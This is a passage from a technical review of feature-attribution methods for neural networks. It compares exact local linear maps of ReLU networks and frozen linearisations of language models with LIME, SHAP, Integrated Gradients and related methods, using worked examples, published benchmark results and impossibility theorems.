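The network's output has no jumps, so when an input leaves the region, the local map's error grows gradually from zero at the boundary, at a rate set by the change in slope. In the running example, raising x2 from 1 to 3 crosses the diagonal at 2, where the slope for x2 increases from 1 to 2. At x2 = 3, the local map predicts 7 and the network gives 8.

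The problem is worse when a change crosses many small regions. Suppose a function of one variable has pieces 0.01 wide, with slopes that alternate between 3 and −1. Over longer distances it rises by about 1 per unit, but the exact weight at any point is either 3, which is three times too large, or −1, which has the wrong sign. A difference of 0.01 in the input can change which weight a user gets, and that difference may be smaller than the measurement error.

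Real networks can have very small linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur traced lines from a black image to a photograph, and the lines crossed thousands of pieces on average. The local map at the photograph describes only the last piece on its line.

### Why smooth models have no regions

The construction works because each layer applies one of a finite number of affine functions, and applies the same one throughout a region. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do not meet this condition in three places.

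Their activation functions are usually smooth. A common one is Swish(x) = x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid rises gradually from 0 to 1. The slope of Swish changes continuously with x, so Swish is not affine on any interval.

A normalisation layer divides a list of numbers by a measure of the list's overall size, so doubling one number changes the results for all the others. No fixed matrix can reproduce the layer, because doubling every number leaves the layer's output unchanged.

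In attention, each position in a text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The network calculates the weights from the same text by multiplying input-dependent numbers together and applying a softmax. Replacing the softmax with a ReLU wouldn't make attention piecewise linear, because the network would still multiply input-dependent numbers together.

A smooth activation function can be approximated by straight pieces, but this greatly increases the number of patterns. With eight pieces per unit, 28 units have 8^28 conceivable patterns, about 2 × 10^25, compared with 268 million for ReLUs. Monke and colleagues conclude that a tree would no longer be feasible. Exact extraction for one input takes hardly any more computation, however, because the input uses only one piece of each unit's function.

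The approximation also affects the weights more than the outputs. If eight equal pieces replace the tanh function between −4 and 4, each unit's output can be wrong by up to about 0.1 and its slope by up to about 0.4. Using ten times as many pieces divides the limit on the output error by 100 but the limit on the slope error by only 10. Finding the effects at a single input doesn't require the approximation, since a backward pass gives the exact gradient of a smooth model. Unlike a ReLU network's gradient, that gradient isn't constant over any region.

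### Freezing a language model at one input

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, takes another approach to transformers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers called an embedding. Golden shows that, for a given text, the model's final embedding equals a sum of matrices multiplied by the input embeddings:

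y = Σ Ji·xi

Each token has its own matrix Ji. Arcadia Science (2025) traces the idea to ReLU networks without biases, where the gradient multiplied by the input equals the output exactly. Many language models also have no biases, but they need an extra step.

In that step, Golden runs the model on the text and freezes three sets of numbers at the values they take there: the divisors in the normalisation layers, the nonlinear factors in the activation functions, and the attention weights. With these fixed, the model is linear, and Golden computes its derivatives to get the matrices.

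The method worked on six families of models, including a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about 10^−6 at ordinary precision. Golden's revised paper, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports an error below 10^−13 at double precision, which is essentially rounding error.

The matrices still differ from the gradient. For a single Swish unit at x = 1, the sigmoid and the output are both 0.731. Freezing the sigmoid gives the function 0.731·x, which is correct at that point. But the true slope is 0.928, because increasing x also increases the sigmoid. At x = 1.1, the unit's output is 0.825. The frozen function gives 0.804, while a straight line with the true slope gives 0.824.

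For a ReLU unit, the frozen factor is the on/off switch, which doesn't change when the input moves slightly, so freezing it gives the true slope. For a single Swish unit, the frozen factor is the output divided by the input sum, the same rule LRP-ε uses.

The map holds only at the exact input, although the title of the first version calls language models "locally linear". Golden states that the matrices are extremely different even a short distance away. Golden thinks this matters less for language models, because real inputs are always whole tokens, not points between them. But replacing a word is a large move in the space of embeddings, so a user can't predict its effect from the map.

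Reproducing the output at one point is also a weak test, because many different matrices can do it. Llama 3 uses units that multiply a Swish function of one weighted sum by another weighted sum. The simplest such unit computes Swish(x1)·x2, which is 2.193 at (1, 3). Golden freezes the Swish factor, leaving 0.731·x2, so x2 gets all the credit. Freezing the sigmoid and x2 instead leaves 2.193·x1, so x1 gets all the credit. Both matrices reproduce the output exactly at this point, but the gradient there is (2.783, 0.731), so both features affect the output.

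Attention raises the same issue. With the attention weights frozen, the map includes the information a word passes on but not its effect on how much attention other words receive. It can therefore seriously understate the influence of a word whose main role is to direct attention elsewhere in the sentence.

The matrices are also too large to read directly. In the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each token's matrix has about 9.4 million entries. Golden breaks each matrix into its strongest components and looks for the words nearest to them. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the nearest words included "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

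In a pilot test, Golden mixed the matrix for "The Golden Gate" into the model's calculation for other texts. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrices capture something meaningful beyond the input they came from, but the paper shows only three such examples.

### Removing words instead of freezing the model

Most attribution methods that need only query access to a language model remove or mask parts of the text and measure how the output changes. The model recalculates its attention and normalisation each time, so these methods do not have to choose which numbers to freeze.

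A text of 1,000 words has 2^1000 combinations of present and absent words, and the effect of one word often depends on others. Suppose a model gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" a score of −2, and both "not" alone and an empty text a score of 0. The Shapley values for "not bad" are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". They correctly add up to 1, but they don't show that "not" changes the score only when "bad" is present. A formula with an interaction term describes all four cases: −2 if "bad" is present, plus 3 if both words are.

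SPEX, a method from 2025, looks for such interactions in texts with up to about 1,000 parts. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three or four, so SPEX can't test each one. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses techniques from error-correcting codes to choose which words to mask so that it can identify those few. A successor, ProxySPEX, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It needs about a tenth as many runs of the language model as SPEX.

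LIME and SHAP are approximate, and their results depend on how they mask words. The masked text may be unlike the model's usual input. But they do estimate what the model would do without a given word. For "not bad", they could show that deleting "not" lowers the score by 3, whereas Golden's matrices reproduce only the output for the original two words.

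## What happens when the methods are run on the same networks

Two attribution methods can give different numbers for the same network because one estimates its quantity badly or because they estimate different quantities. The example network is small enough to compute every method's answer without sampling error, which helps to distinguish these two causes. The table gives the numbers for x1 and x2 at the input (2, 1), where the output is 5, first with the reference (0, 0) and then with (1.5, 0.5). The table also includes BreakDown, a relative of SHAP that adds the features in a single order and credits each with the change it makes.

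| Method | Type of number | Reference (0, 0) | Reference (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction, gradient, OpenAPI | Effect | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | Effect, averaged nearby | 2.60 and 1.08 | 2.60 and 1.08 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-ε | Contribution | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| LRP, positive inputs only | Contribution | 3.67 and 1.33 | 3.67 and 1.33 |
| LIME, four masks with equal weights | Contribution | 4.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
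| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | Contribution | 4.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| BreakDown, x1 first | Contribution | 4 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale), DeepSHAP | Contribution | 4.67 and 0.33 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | Contribution | 4.17 and 0.83 | 1.5 and 0.5 |

With the reference (0, 0), the methods' values for x1 range from 2.60 to 6, and none of this variation comes from sampling error. With the reference (1.5, 0.5), every method that uses a reference gives 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. The two effects and the two older backward rules stay the same because they don't use a reference.

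### When the methods have to agree

The agreement in the last column follows from the geometry. Let w and c be the weights and intercept of the linear region that contains the input x. Suppose that this region also contains the reference x′ and every mixture that takes some features from x and the rest from x′.

For Shapley values, the output for a coalition S is then

v(S) = c + Σ wi·xi + Σ wi·x′i

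where the first sum covers the features in S and the second covers the others. When feature i joins, only its own term changes, from wi·x′i to wi·xi. Its marginal contribution is therefore wi(xi − x′i) for every coalition, and so is the average over all orders.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x. The region is convex, so it contains the whole line, and the gradient equals w at every point on it. The average is therefore also w, and multiplying each wi by the change in feature i gives wi(xi − x′i) again.

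The reference (1.5, 0.5) meets the condition because the mixtures (2, 0.5) and (1.5, 1) both lie in the same wedge as (2, 1). Both methods therefore give 1.5 and 0.5. LIME gives the same values because the output is affine in the switches, so least squares without a penalty fits it exactly. BreakDown also gives them because the order makes no difference, as does DeepLIFT because no unit turns on or off.

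Integrated Gradients equals weight times difference under a weaker condition than Shapley values do. The input and the reference only need to share a region, because the line between them then stays inside it, even if some of the mixtures fall outside. With the reference (0.75, 0.5), Integrated Gradients still gives weight times difference, 3.75 and 0.5. The Shapley values are 3.625 and 0.625, because the mixture (0.75, 1) lies across the diagonal crease.

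Thirty features have more than a billion mixtures, but there is no need to test them one by one. Take a unit that is on, with sum zj at the input and slopes gji under the local map. Its lowest sum over all the mixtures is

zj − Σ max(0, gji(xi − x′i))

because the worst mixture replaces exactly those features whose replacement lowers the sum. If this is at least zero for every unit that is on, and the mirror-image condition holds for every unit that is off, all the mixtures lie in the region. For the reference (1.5, 0.5), the lowest sums are 1 and 0.5. For (0.75, 0.5), the second unit's lowest sum is −0.25, so the check fails.

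This check will usually fail for ordinary references such as an average case or a black image. Lee and colleagues found test images a median of 0.0006 from their nearest boundary, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's lines from a black image crossed thousands of pieces. SHAP usually averages over background cases, so the condition has to hold for every one of them. If it does, each contribution is wi(xi − mean of xi), but the network is then linear over all that data and a linear model would have worked as well.

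### OpenBox and LIME on photographs of clothing

Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on two tasks from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale photographs of clothing. One network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and the other distinguished coats from pullovers. They used 600 test images for each task because LIME could not process all 6,000 in a day.

The first test compared the probability of one class as computed from the network, OpenBox's local map and LIME's surrogate. OpenBox's values matched the network's on every image. LIME's values differed from the network's somewhat for boots and bags and greatly for coats and pullovers, and some were below 0 or above 1.

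OpenBox's perfect score is a check on the code, since its local map is the network's own function written another way. LIME gave impossible probabilities partly because it fitted a weighted sum to a probability, and a weighted sum can fall outside the range 0 to 1. Fitting the surrogate to the logit and then converting the result would always give a valid probability, but that probability could still be wrong. The gap between LIME's surrogate and the network at the explained input is more serious, and it is consistent with the gaps that Koriche and colleagues found in all 160 of their cases.

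Chu and colleagues think LIME did worse on coats and pullovers because those classes are harder to distinguish, which makes the decision boundary more complicated. They may be right, but the training images for coats and pullovers occupied only 23 linear regions, compared with 78 for boots and bags. LIME may instead have done better on boots and bags because that network, which was right 99.9% of the time, gave nearly every image a probability close to 0 or 1. If small perturbations leave the probability there, even a constant would fit it well.

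The second test compared each image's explanation with that of its nearest neighbour, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional. OpenBox scored 1 on about half the images, and LIME scored lower throughout.

Half is a high share, probably largely because the networks were small, with only ten hidden units each. When the images occupy a few dozen regions, neighbours often share one. In the larger digit networks that Barua and colleagues examined, almost every image had its own region, so identical weights would be rare. LIME's lower scores reflect both differences between similar images and the randomness of its sampling. Running LIME twice on the same image would show how much is due to sampling.

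### Estimating the same weights with OpenAPI and LIME

To measure estimation error, Cong and colleagues compared different estimates of the same quantity, the weights of the log-odds, which OpenAPI recovers. They changed LIME to fit log-odds instead of probabilities, so that its coefficients estimated these weights, and tried it with ordinary least squares and with ridge regression. They also tested OpenAPI without its extra checking equation, and ZOO, which estimates each slope from one query on each side of the input.

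The models were a ReLU network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units and a logistic model tree, which is a decision tree with a linear classifier at each leaf. One of each was trained on handwritten digits and one of each on Fashion-MNIST, and the methods were run on 1,000 test images from each dataset. The correct weights came from OpenBox for the networks and from the leaf classifiers for the trees. The error was measured by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute errors in all the weights.

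OpenAPI had the smallest error for all four models. The other methods require the user to choose how far from the input to sample, and Cong and colleagues tried distances of 10^−2, 10^−4 and 10^−8. Errors rose once the distance was large enough for samples to leave the input's region. At 10^−4, ZOO's samples stayed in that region for every image when the models were trees, but when they were networks, samples left it for 0.5% of clothing images and 1% of digits. No single distance suits every input, because an input can be arbitrarily close to a boundary.

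Very small distances magnified rounding errors. If a log-odds is off by one millionth, dividing by a distance of 10^−8 puts the slope off by 100.

The ridge version of LIME did badly at all distances, and ordinary least squares did much better. Cong and colleagues found that, at small distances, the ridge fit shrank to a constant. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 samples move each feature independently by up to 0.01, and that the penalty is the sum of the squared coefficients, with a weight of 1. The total squared variation in a feature is then about 1,000 × 0.01²/3, or 0.033, which is much smaller than the penalty's weight. The fit therefore keeps about 3% of each true slope, and the example network's weights of 3 and 1 would come out as roughly 0.10 and 0.03.

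This failure comes from combining a fixed penalty with very close samples. LIME normally samples far more widely, so the result is weak evidence about its usual errors. But it does show that a query-only surrogate can recover the local weights quite well when the user drops the penalty and chooses a suitable sampling distance. OpenAPI has the advantage of finding that distance automatically.

Cong and colleagues also compared OpenAPI with gradient methods and the original LIME by altering pixels. They ranked the pixels by the absolute size of their attributions and changed up to 200 of them, setting those with positive attributions to 0 and those with negative ones to 1. Altering the pixels OpenAPI chose usually changed the prediction the most. Gradient times input did better than Integrated Gradients, LIME did worse than most of the gradient methods, and saliency maps did worst.

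The rule favours methods that report signed effects. Saliency maps take the absolute value of the gradient, so they don't show which way to change a pixel. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, even if turning it white would lower the score, so the rule reaches those pixels last. Neither result means that the method miscalculated its own quantity.

The same caution applies to their finding that OpenAPI gave more similar explanations for neighbouring images than the gradient methods did. They argue that gradients differ between inputs even within one region. The plain gradient of a probability does, but the plain gradient of a logit is constant throughout a region.

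### Rankings and random seeds in the Re3 tests

Barua and colleagues asked whether Re3 ranks features in the same order as LIME and SHAP. For each of five datasets, they averaged each feature's contributions over the test cases and compared the resulting rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. They then ran each method 50 times on 15 test cases, with different random seeds, and measured how well the rankings from different runs agreed. The table gives both results for the networks with three hidden layers.

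| Dataset | Features | Re3 and LIME agree | Re3 and SHAP agree | LIME agrees with itself | SHAP agrees with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.677 | 0.941 |
| Seeds | 7 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.671 | 0.915 |
| Phone sensors | 6 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.669 | 0.807 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.732 | 0.720 |
| Spambase | 57 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.094 | 0.508 |

The agreement is fairly strong except between Re3 and LIME on Spambase. The perfect scores on Iris could more easily arise by chance, because its four features can be ranked in only 24 ways. Swapping two adjacent features lowers a perfect score to 0.80, which is the score between LIME and Re3 on the two-layer Iris network.

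Barua and colleagues also report NDCG, a measure that gives more weight to the top of a ranking. NDCG was at least 0.86 in every comparison, and 0.93 for LIME on Spambase, where the rank correlation was only 0.48. But NDCG can be high even for a poor ranking. If all the features had equal importance, for example, every order would score 1.

Re3's weights are exact whether or not LIME and SHAP agree with them, although the Re3 paper treats the agreement as support for the method. Re3's contributions also measure something slightly different. They shrink as the network becomes more confident. With two classes, they include the factor p(1 − p), which is about 36 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.993, so Re3's averages depend mostly on the cases where the network is unsure. SHAP has no such factor, and a confident prediction can have large contributions because it is far from the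 average output.

Re3 scored 1.000 on every dataset in the seed test, as would any method without a random step, even one that just listed the features alphabetically. The score shows that a developer who repeats the calculation will get the same answer, which is convenient for debugging, but it doesn't show that the answer is useful.

For LIME and SHAP, the test measures sampling error. On Spambase, two LIME runs on the same email ranked the words in almost unrelated orders. Part of this may come from features with contributions near zero, whose order is mostly noise. But the top feature also changed 648 times over 750 explanations for LIME and 419 times for SHAP. More samples would reduce these errors. LIME's ranking averaged over the whole test set agrees with Re3's better than its single explanations agree with each other, presumably because averaging cancels much of the noise.

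SHAP's rankings were slightly less stable than LIME's on the diabetes survey, and the sizes of its contributions varied more than LIME's on four of the five datasets.

The seed test also doesn't compare the explanations of similar inputs. A method can give the same explanation for an input on every run and still explain two almost identical applicants differently. In the example network, the exact weights are 3 and 1 at (2, 1.99) but 2 and 2 at (2, 2.01). The nearest-neighbour test from Chu and colleagues does compare similar inputs, and OpenBox's weights differed between neighbours for about half of their images.

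Barua and colleagues also compared the average importance of the top features with that of the bottom ones. On the three-layer Spambase network, the difference was highly significant for all three methods. This is weak evidence for any of them, because the researchers had already sorted the features by importance, and even random numbers, once sorted, have a higher average in the top half than in the bottom half.

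### Weight times input as the "ground truth"

In contrast, Monke and colleagues found large differences on every dataset when they compared RENTT with LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. They present these differences as failures of the other three methods to reproduce the ground truth. Their ground truth for each feature is the exact local weight multiplied by the feature's value, which is the same as gradient times input.

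The comparison used networks with hidden layers of eight and four units. The other methods ran with default settings and up to 1,000 background cases. Relative error was calculated as the root-mean-square difference between two attributions, divided by their average size.

| Dataset | Task | LIME and SHAP | SHAP and BreakDown | SHAP and RENTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | Regression | 40% | Under 0.001% | 199% |
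| Linear function | Regression | 55% | 0.04% | 383% |
| Diabetes progression | Regression | 73% | 37% | 478% |
| California Housing | Regression | 221% | 328% | 549% |
| Iris | Classification | 160% | 124% | 2,548% |
| Diabetes diagnosis | Classification | 76% | 44% | 2,391% |
| Wine | Classification | 496% | 351% | 3,926% |
| Car Evaluation | Classification | 132% | 193% | 10,379% |

The first two rows are the easiest to interpret because the true functions are known. For the absolute value |x|, the local weight is −1 below zero and 1 above, so weight times input is |x|. SHAP measures from the average output, which is 0.5, and gives |x| − 0.5. At x = 0.2, RENTT gives 0.2 with a constant of 0, and SHAP gives −0.3 with a constant of 0.5, so both add up to the correct output. The 199% error comes entirely from the fixed difference of 0.5 between the two methods' reference points.

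Monke and colleagues point this out themselves, and say that SHAP and BreakDown agree with RENTT once they correct for the constant. They leave the correction out of their measurements because they consider the constant part of how each method works. LIME still differs from RENTT after the correction, as its values for |x| form flat steps, probably because of its bins.

The linear function is 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3. RENTT gives each feature its weight times its value, while SHAP gives it its weight times its distance from the mean, so the two differ by a fixed offset for each feature. The measured difference was 0.326 with a standard deviation of 0.005 across cases, which is consistent with this. The offset can also change the ranking. If x1 and x2 both average 0.1 and an input has x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.3, RENTT gives 0.4 and 0.3, while SHAP gives 0 and 0.2. RENTT ranks x1 higher because it measures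 contributions from zero, but SHAP measures them from the average case, and x1 is at its average.

They make a similar complaint about Shapley Effects and SAGE, two methods that score features over a whole dataset, which they say give the most important feature a disproportionate share. For the linear function, Shapley Effects gave x1 a score of 0.057 and x2 0.0034, a ratio of about 17, although the ratio of their weights is 4. But Shapley Effects divides up the variance of the output, and when features are independent, each feature's share is its squared weight times its variance. If x1 and x2 have equal variance, their scores should therefore have a ratio of 16.

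RENTT computes the network's local weights correctly, but multiplying them by the inputs makes the result depend on where the input scale puts zero. Suppose a network's output rises by 0.1 for each degree of temperature. At 20 degrees Celsius, weight times input is 2. If an engineer rewrites the same network to take temperatures in kelvin, weight times input becomes 29.3. The weight is still 0.1, and the SHAP value is unchanged because it depends only on differences in temperature.

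Scaling probably also explains much of the contrast with the Re3 results. Barua and colleagues standardised their inputs, so zero is each feature's training average, and weight times input uses nearly the same reference as SHAP. Monke and colleagues scaled their datasets to run from 0 to 1, so zero is each feature's lowest value. On Iris, which both groups used, Barua and colleagues found that the exact method and SHAP ranked the four features identically, while Monke and colleagues found a relative error of 2,548%. The two groups used different measures and networks, but this difference in scaling alone could produce a large gap.

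### Logits, probabilities and very large percentages

The errors for classification are several times larger than those for regression, most likely because the methods explained different outputs. RENTT's formula leaves out the softmax, so its contributions are parts of a logit. Judging by the size of their contributions, the other methods appear to have explained probabilities. On Car Evaluation, SHAP's contributions averaged about 0.06 in size, which is plausible for six parts of a probability. The difference from RENTT was 5.93, while a probability can be at most 1.

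The table shows how much these choices matter for the example network when its output is the logit for one class and the other class's logit is always 0. It compares exact Shapley values with the weight-times-input values, 6 and 1, by dividing their root-mean-square difference by the average size of the Shapley values.

| Output explained | Reference | Exact Shapley values | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
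| Logit | (0, 0) | 4.5 and 0.5 | 45% |
| Logit | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 320% |
| Probability | (0, 0) | 0.488 and 0.006 | 1,606% |

All of these numbers are exact, so none of the 1,606% comes from estimation error. The percentage is so high mainly because it divides a difference in logits by the size of a probability.

The divisor also inflates the reported errors. Monke and colleagues define the relative error using the average size of both attributions, but their published figures match dividing by the first method's size alone. For |x|, SHAP's contributions average about 0.25 in size, and 0.49 divided by 0.25 gives roughly the reported 199%. Dividing by the average for both methods would give about 130%. The same change would reduce 1,606% to 211% in the last row of the example, and would probably reduce the 10,379% for Car Evaluation to a few hundred percent.

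Monke and colleagues also ran LIME, SHAP and BreakDown on each network and on the decision tree that RENTT made from it. On the three datasets with more than two classes, the results for the networks and the trees differed by 150% to 278%. They conclude that the methods depend on how the model is implemented.

That can't be the whole explanation, because all three methods only run the model and record its outputs. If two models give the same output for every query, the results can differ only through random sampling. Sampling is unlikely to be the cause, since BreakDown's results for the two-class diabetes data differed by only 0.0005%. Perhaps the network and the tree returned different kinds of output for multi-class tasks. Or the two models may have differed on the perturbed inputs, because RENTT leaves out branches for activation patterns that don't occur in the data.

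The two models seem to match more closely on the regression datasets, so the same test gives a rough idea of the sampling error there. For diabetes progression, SHAP's results differed by 22% between the network and the tree but by 478% from RENTT's, so most of the disagreement with RENTT must come from something other than sampling. On California Housing, the difference between SHAP's results for the network and the tree averaged 52% and varied greatly between cases, so noise may account for more of SHAP's disagreement with LIME and BreakDown on that dataset.

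A fairer comparison would use every method to explain the logit, and would replace weight times input with weight times the input's difference from the background average. Any remaining disagreement would come from sampling, LIME's settings or the network's behaviour in other regions. SHAP is meant to include that behaviour and the local map to exclude it, so disagreement from this last source would not be an error in either method.

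### Running times

RENTT's speed advantage doesn't depend on any of this. It was about 300 to 500 times faster than LIME, 600 to 2,900 times faster than BreakDown and 1,800 to 7,500 times faster than SHAP. It took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds, while the others took tens or hundreds of seconds, as expected, because they run the network many times for each explanation. Most of RENTT's time goes into building the tree, which isn't necessary for explaining a single case because one backward pass gives the same weights.

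These savings require access to the weights. Someone who can only query the model needs a broadly similar number of queries for exact and approximate explanations. OpenAPI needed roughly 8,000 queries to explain an image with 784 pixels, compared with the 5,000 samples that Ribeiro and colleagues used when timing LIME.

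## Checking whether an attribution supports the conclusion drawn from it

A correctly calculated attribution can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes researchers who computed Shapley values for the eligibility criteria of cancer trials and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the survival results. But a Shapley value is an average of a feature's marginal contributions, so it can be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel out.

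People commonly draw three kinds of conclusion from attributions, and each needs different evidence:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model ignores this feature | The output stays the same when only this feature changes, at every input the claim covers |
| Changing this feature would change the decision | The output at the changed input falls on the other side of the decision threshold |
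| This feature matters in the world | The model is accurate, other equally accurate models rely on the feature too, and any causal claim has separate support |

An attribution alone is rarely enough evidence for the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a feature's weight of zero at one input only shows that small changes to the feature there don't affect the output. Someone with a ReLU network's parameters can sometimes show more, because if all the first-layer weights on a feature are zero, that feature has no effect on the output at any input.

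### New seeds and new references

The simplest check is to repeat the calculation with a new random seed. If LIME or KernelSHAP then ranks the features differently, the ranking isn't reliable at that sample size. But a method can give the same wrong answer every time, and a method without a random step always passes, as Re3 did. Retraining the network with a new seed is a separate check of whether the conclusion holds for other networks trained the same way.

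Users can also check a conclusion by changing the reference. For the example network at (2, 1), x1 has the larger Shapley value with the reference (0, 0) or (1.5, 0.5), but with (2, 0) x1 contributes nothing and x2 contributes 1. All three answers are correct, so a user who concludes that x1 was the main reason for the output has to add "compared with (0, 0)". This check can't show which reference is right, and it doesn't test effects, which have no reference.

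### Comparing methods

Many practitioners compare several methods and hope that they agree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 often see the methods disagree. Twenty-four think the raw numbers from different methods can't be compared, so they compare the top features, their order and the signs of their attributions.

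Krishna and colleagues measured the disagreement between six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used criminal-risk scores with seven features, German credit applications with 20 features, news articles, and photographs. Their six measures included the share of top features that two methods have in common, the share that also have the same rank, and the rank correlation over all features. They took enough samples for the attributions to stabilize, and for the criminal-risk data they evaluated all 128 coalitions of features, so sampling error explains little of the disagreement.

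For the criminal-risk network, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods had negative rank correlations in several cases. For the news classifier, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked superpixels in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients' and SmoothGrad's pixel rankings was only 0.001.

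On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The first pair measures effects, and the second measures contributions. Much of the disagreement is therefore between methods that correctly measure different things.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of when methods should differ. They show that eight methods all find the linear model that best approximates the original, but over different sets of inputs and with different definitions of "best". (C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of switching them off.)

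| Method | Inputs where the linear model should match | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by anything from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
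| LIME | The input with features switched off, mostly a few at a time | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The same, with Shapley's weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature switched off | Outputs |

If the model is linear, the first three methods return its weights and the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value (with zero as the reference). Any other disagreement on a linear model points to an error or too few samples. On a nonlinear model, the methods should differ whenever the model behaves differently on their sets of inputs. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the best linear model's largest error over the whole input space. The user may not care about that other neighbourhood.

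One recommendation for continuous features is to use methods that recover a linear model's weights. This is good advice for someone who wants to know the features' effects, but it would rule out methods that report contributions, even when a user wants to know what separates one case from another.

Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. LIME and SHAP can agree because both query the model on the same unrealistic inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents training for agreement as a practical aid that lets developers control how much explanations of a model disagree. But once a developer has trained a network to make two methods agree, their agreement no longer provides independent support for either.

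### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attributions depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting from the output layer and working backwards, and checked whether the attribution maps changed. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, barely changed when they randomised the later layers. Guided backpropagation maps therefore can't explain what those layers had learned.

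Exact weights pass this test almost automatically. If random output weights of −1 and 3 replace the example network's 2 and 1, its local weights at (2, 1) change from (3, 1) to (2, −4). But the test only detects methods that ignore the network. A faulty method that doubled the first weight and halved the second would also pass. Monke and colleagues note that Yona and Greenfeld criticised these tests in 2021 and concluded that evaluating attribution maps by anything more than visual inspection remains a fundamental challenge.

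### Deleting features and measuring again

Deletion tests alter the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output changes. A larger change counts in the method's favour. Testers can also alter the lowest-ranked features, in which case a smaller change is better.

Han and colleagues tested attribution methods in two ways on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. When they replaced features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

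For the investor with $100,000 in one investment and $1,000 in the other, setting the first investment to zero lowers the prediction more, but adding or removing a dollar makes more difference in the second. Replacing features with zero therefore favors methods that measure contributions, while adding noise favors methods that measure effects. A deletion test is useful when it makes the kind of change the user has in mind, but it can't establish which method is best in general.

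Altered inputs may also be unlike any real case. Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test from Hooker and colleagues, deals with this by retraining the model on data without the top features. However, the retrained model may use other information. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal and the model uses only x1. A model retrained without x1 can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so x1 would wrongly appear unimportant to the original model. Krishna and colleagues note that many people who need explanations can't retrain the model.

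### Testing the predicted change directly

A user can find out what happens when a feature changes by changing it and running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for some of the most popular attribution methods, there may be no substitute for this direct test.

Their main theorem, in a paper that PNAS published in 2024, covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the contributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs.
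- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) misread the theorem as proof that the two cannot coexist.

The theorem concerns how the output behaves as one feature varies within a fixed window around its current value. A user wants to distinguish between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. The theorem requires that some reference inputs have feature values outside the window. It also requires that the class of possible models include models that show either behaviour inside the window and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

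Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit on any rule that guesses the behaviour from the attribution. If p is the rule's lowest probability of being right across models with the first behaviour, and q is its lowest across models with the second, then p + q is at most 1. Guessing by coin toss also gives p + q = 1.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is x = 2, the reference is x = 0, and the window runs from 1.5 to 2.5. Inside the window, one model outputs x and another outputs 4 − x, so both output 2 at the input. Outside the window, let both models change slope so that they output −1 at the reference. Completeness then forces the contribution to be 3 in both cases, although raising x inside the window raises one output and lowers the other. If the first model instead output 5 at the reference, its contribution would be −3 with no change inside the window. The same models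 work with more features, because linearity reduces the problem to the one feature they use.

This rules out reliable answers to two common questions: whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output is insensitive to a feature. But this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP does no better than chance on the networks people actually train.

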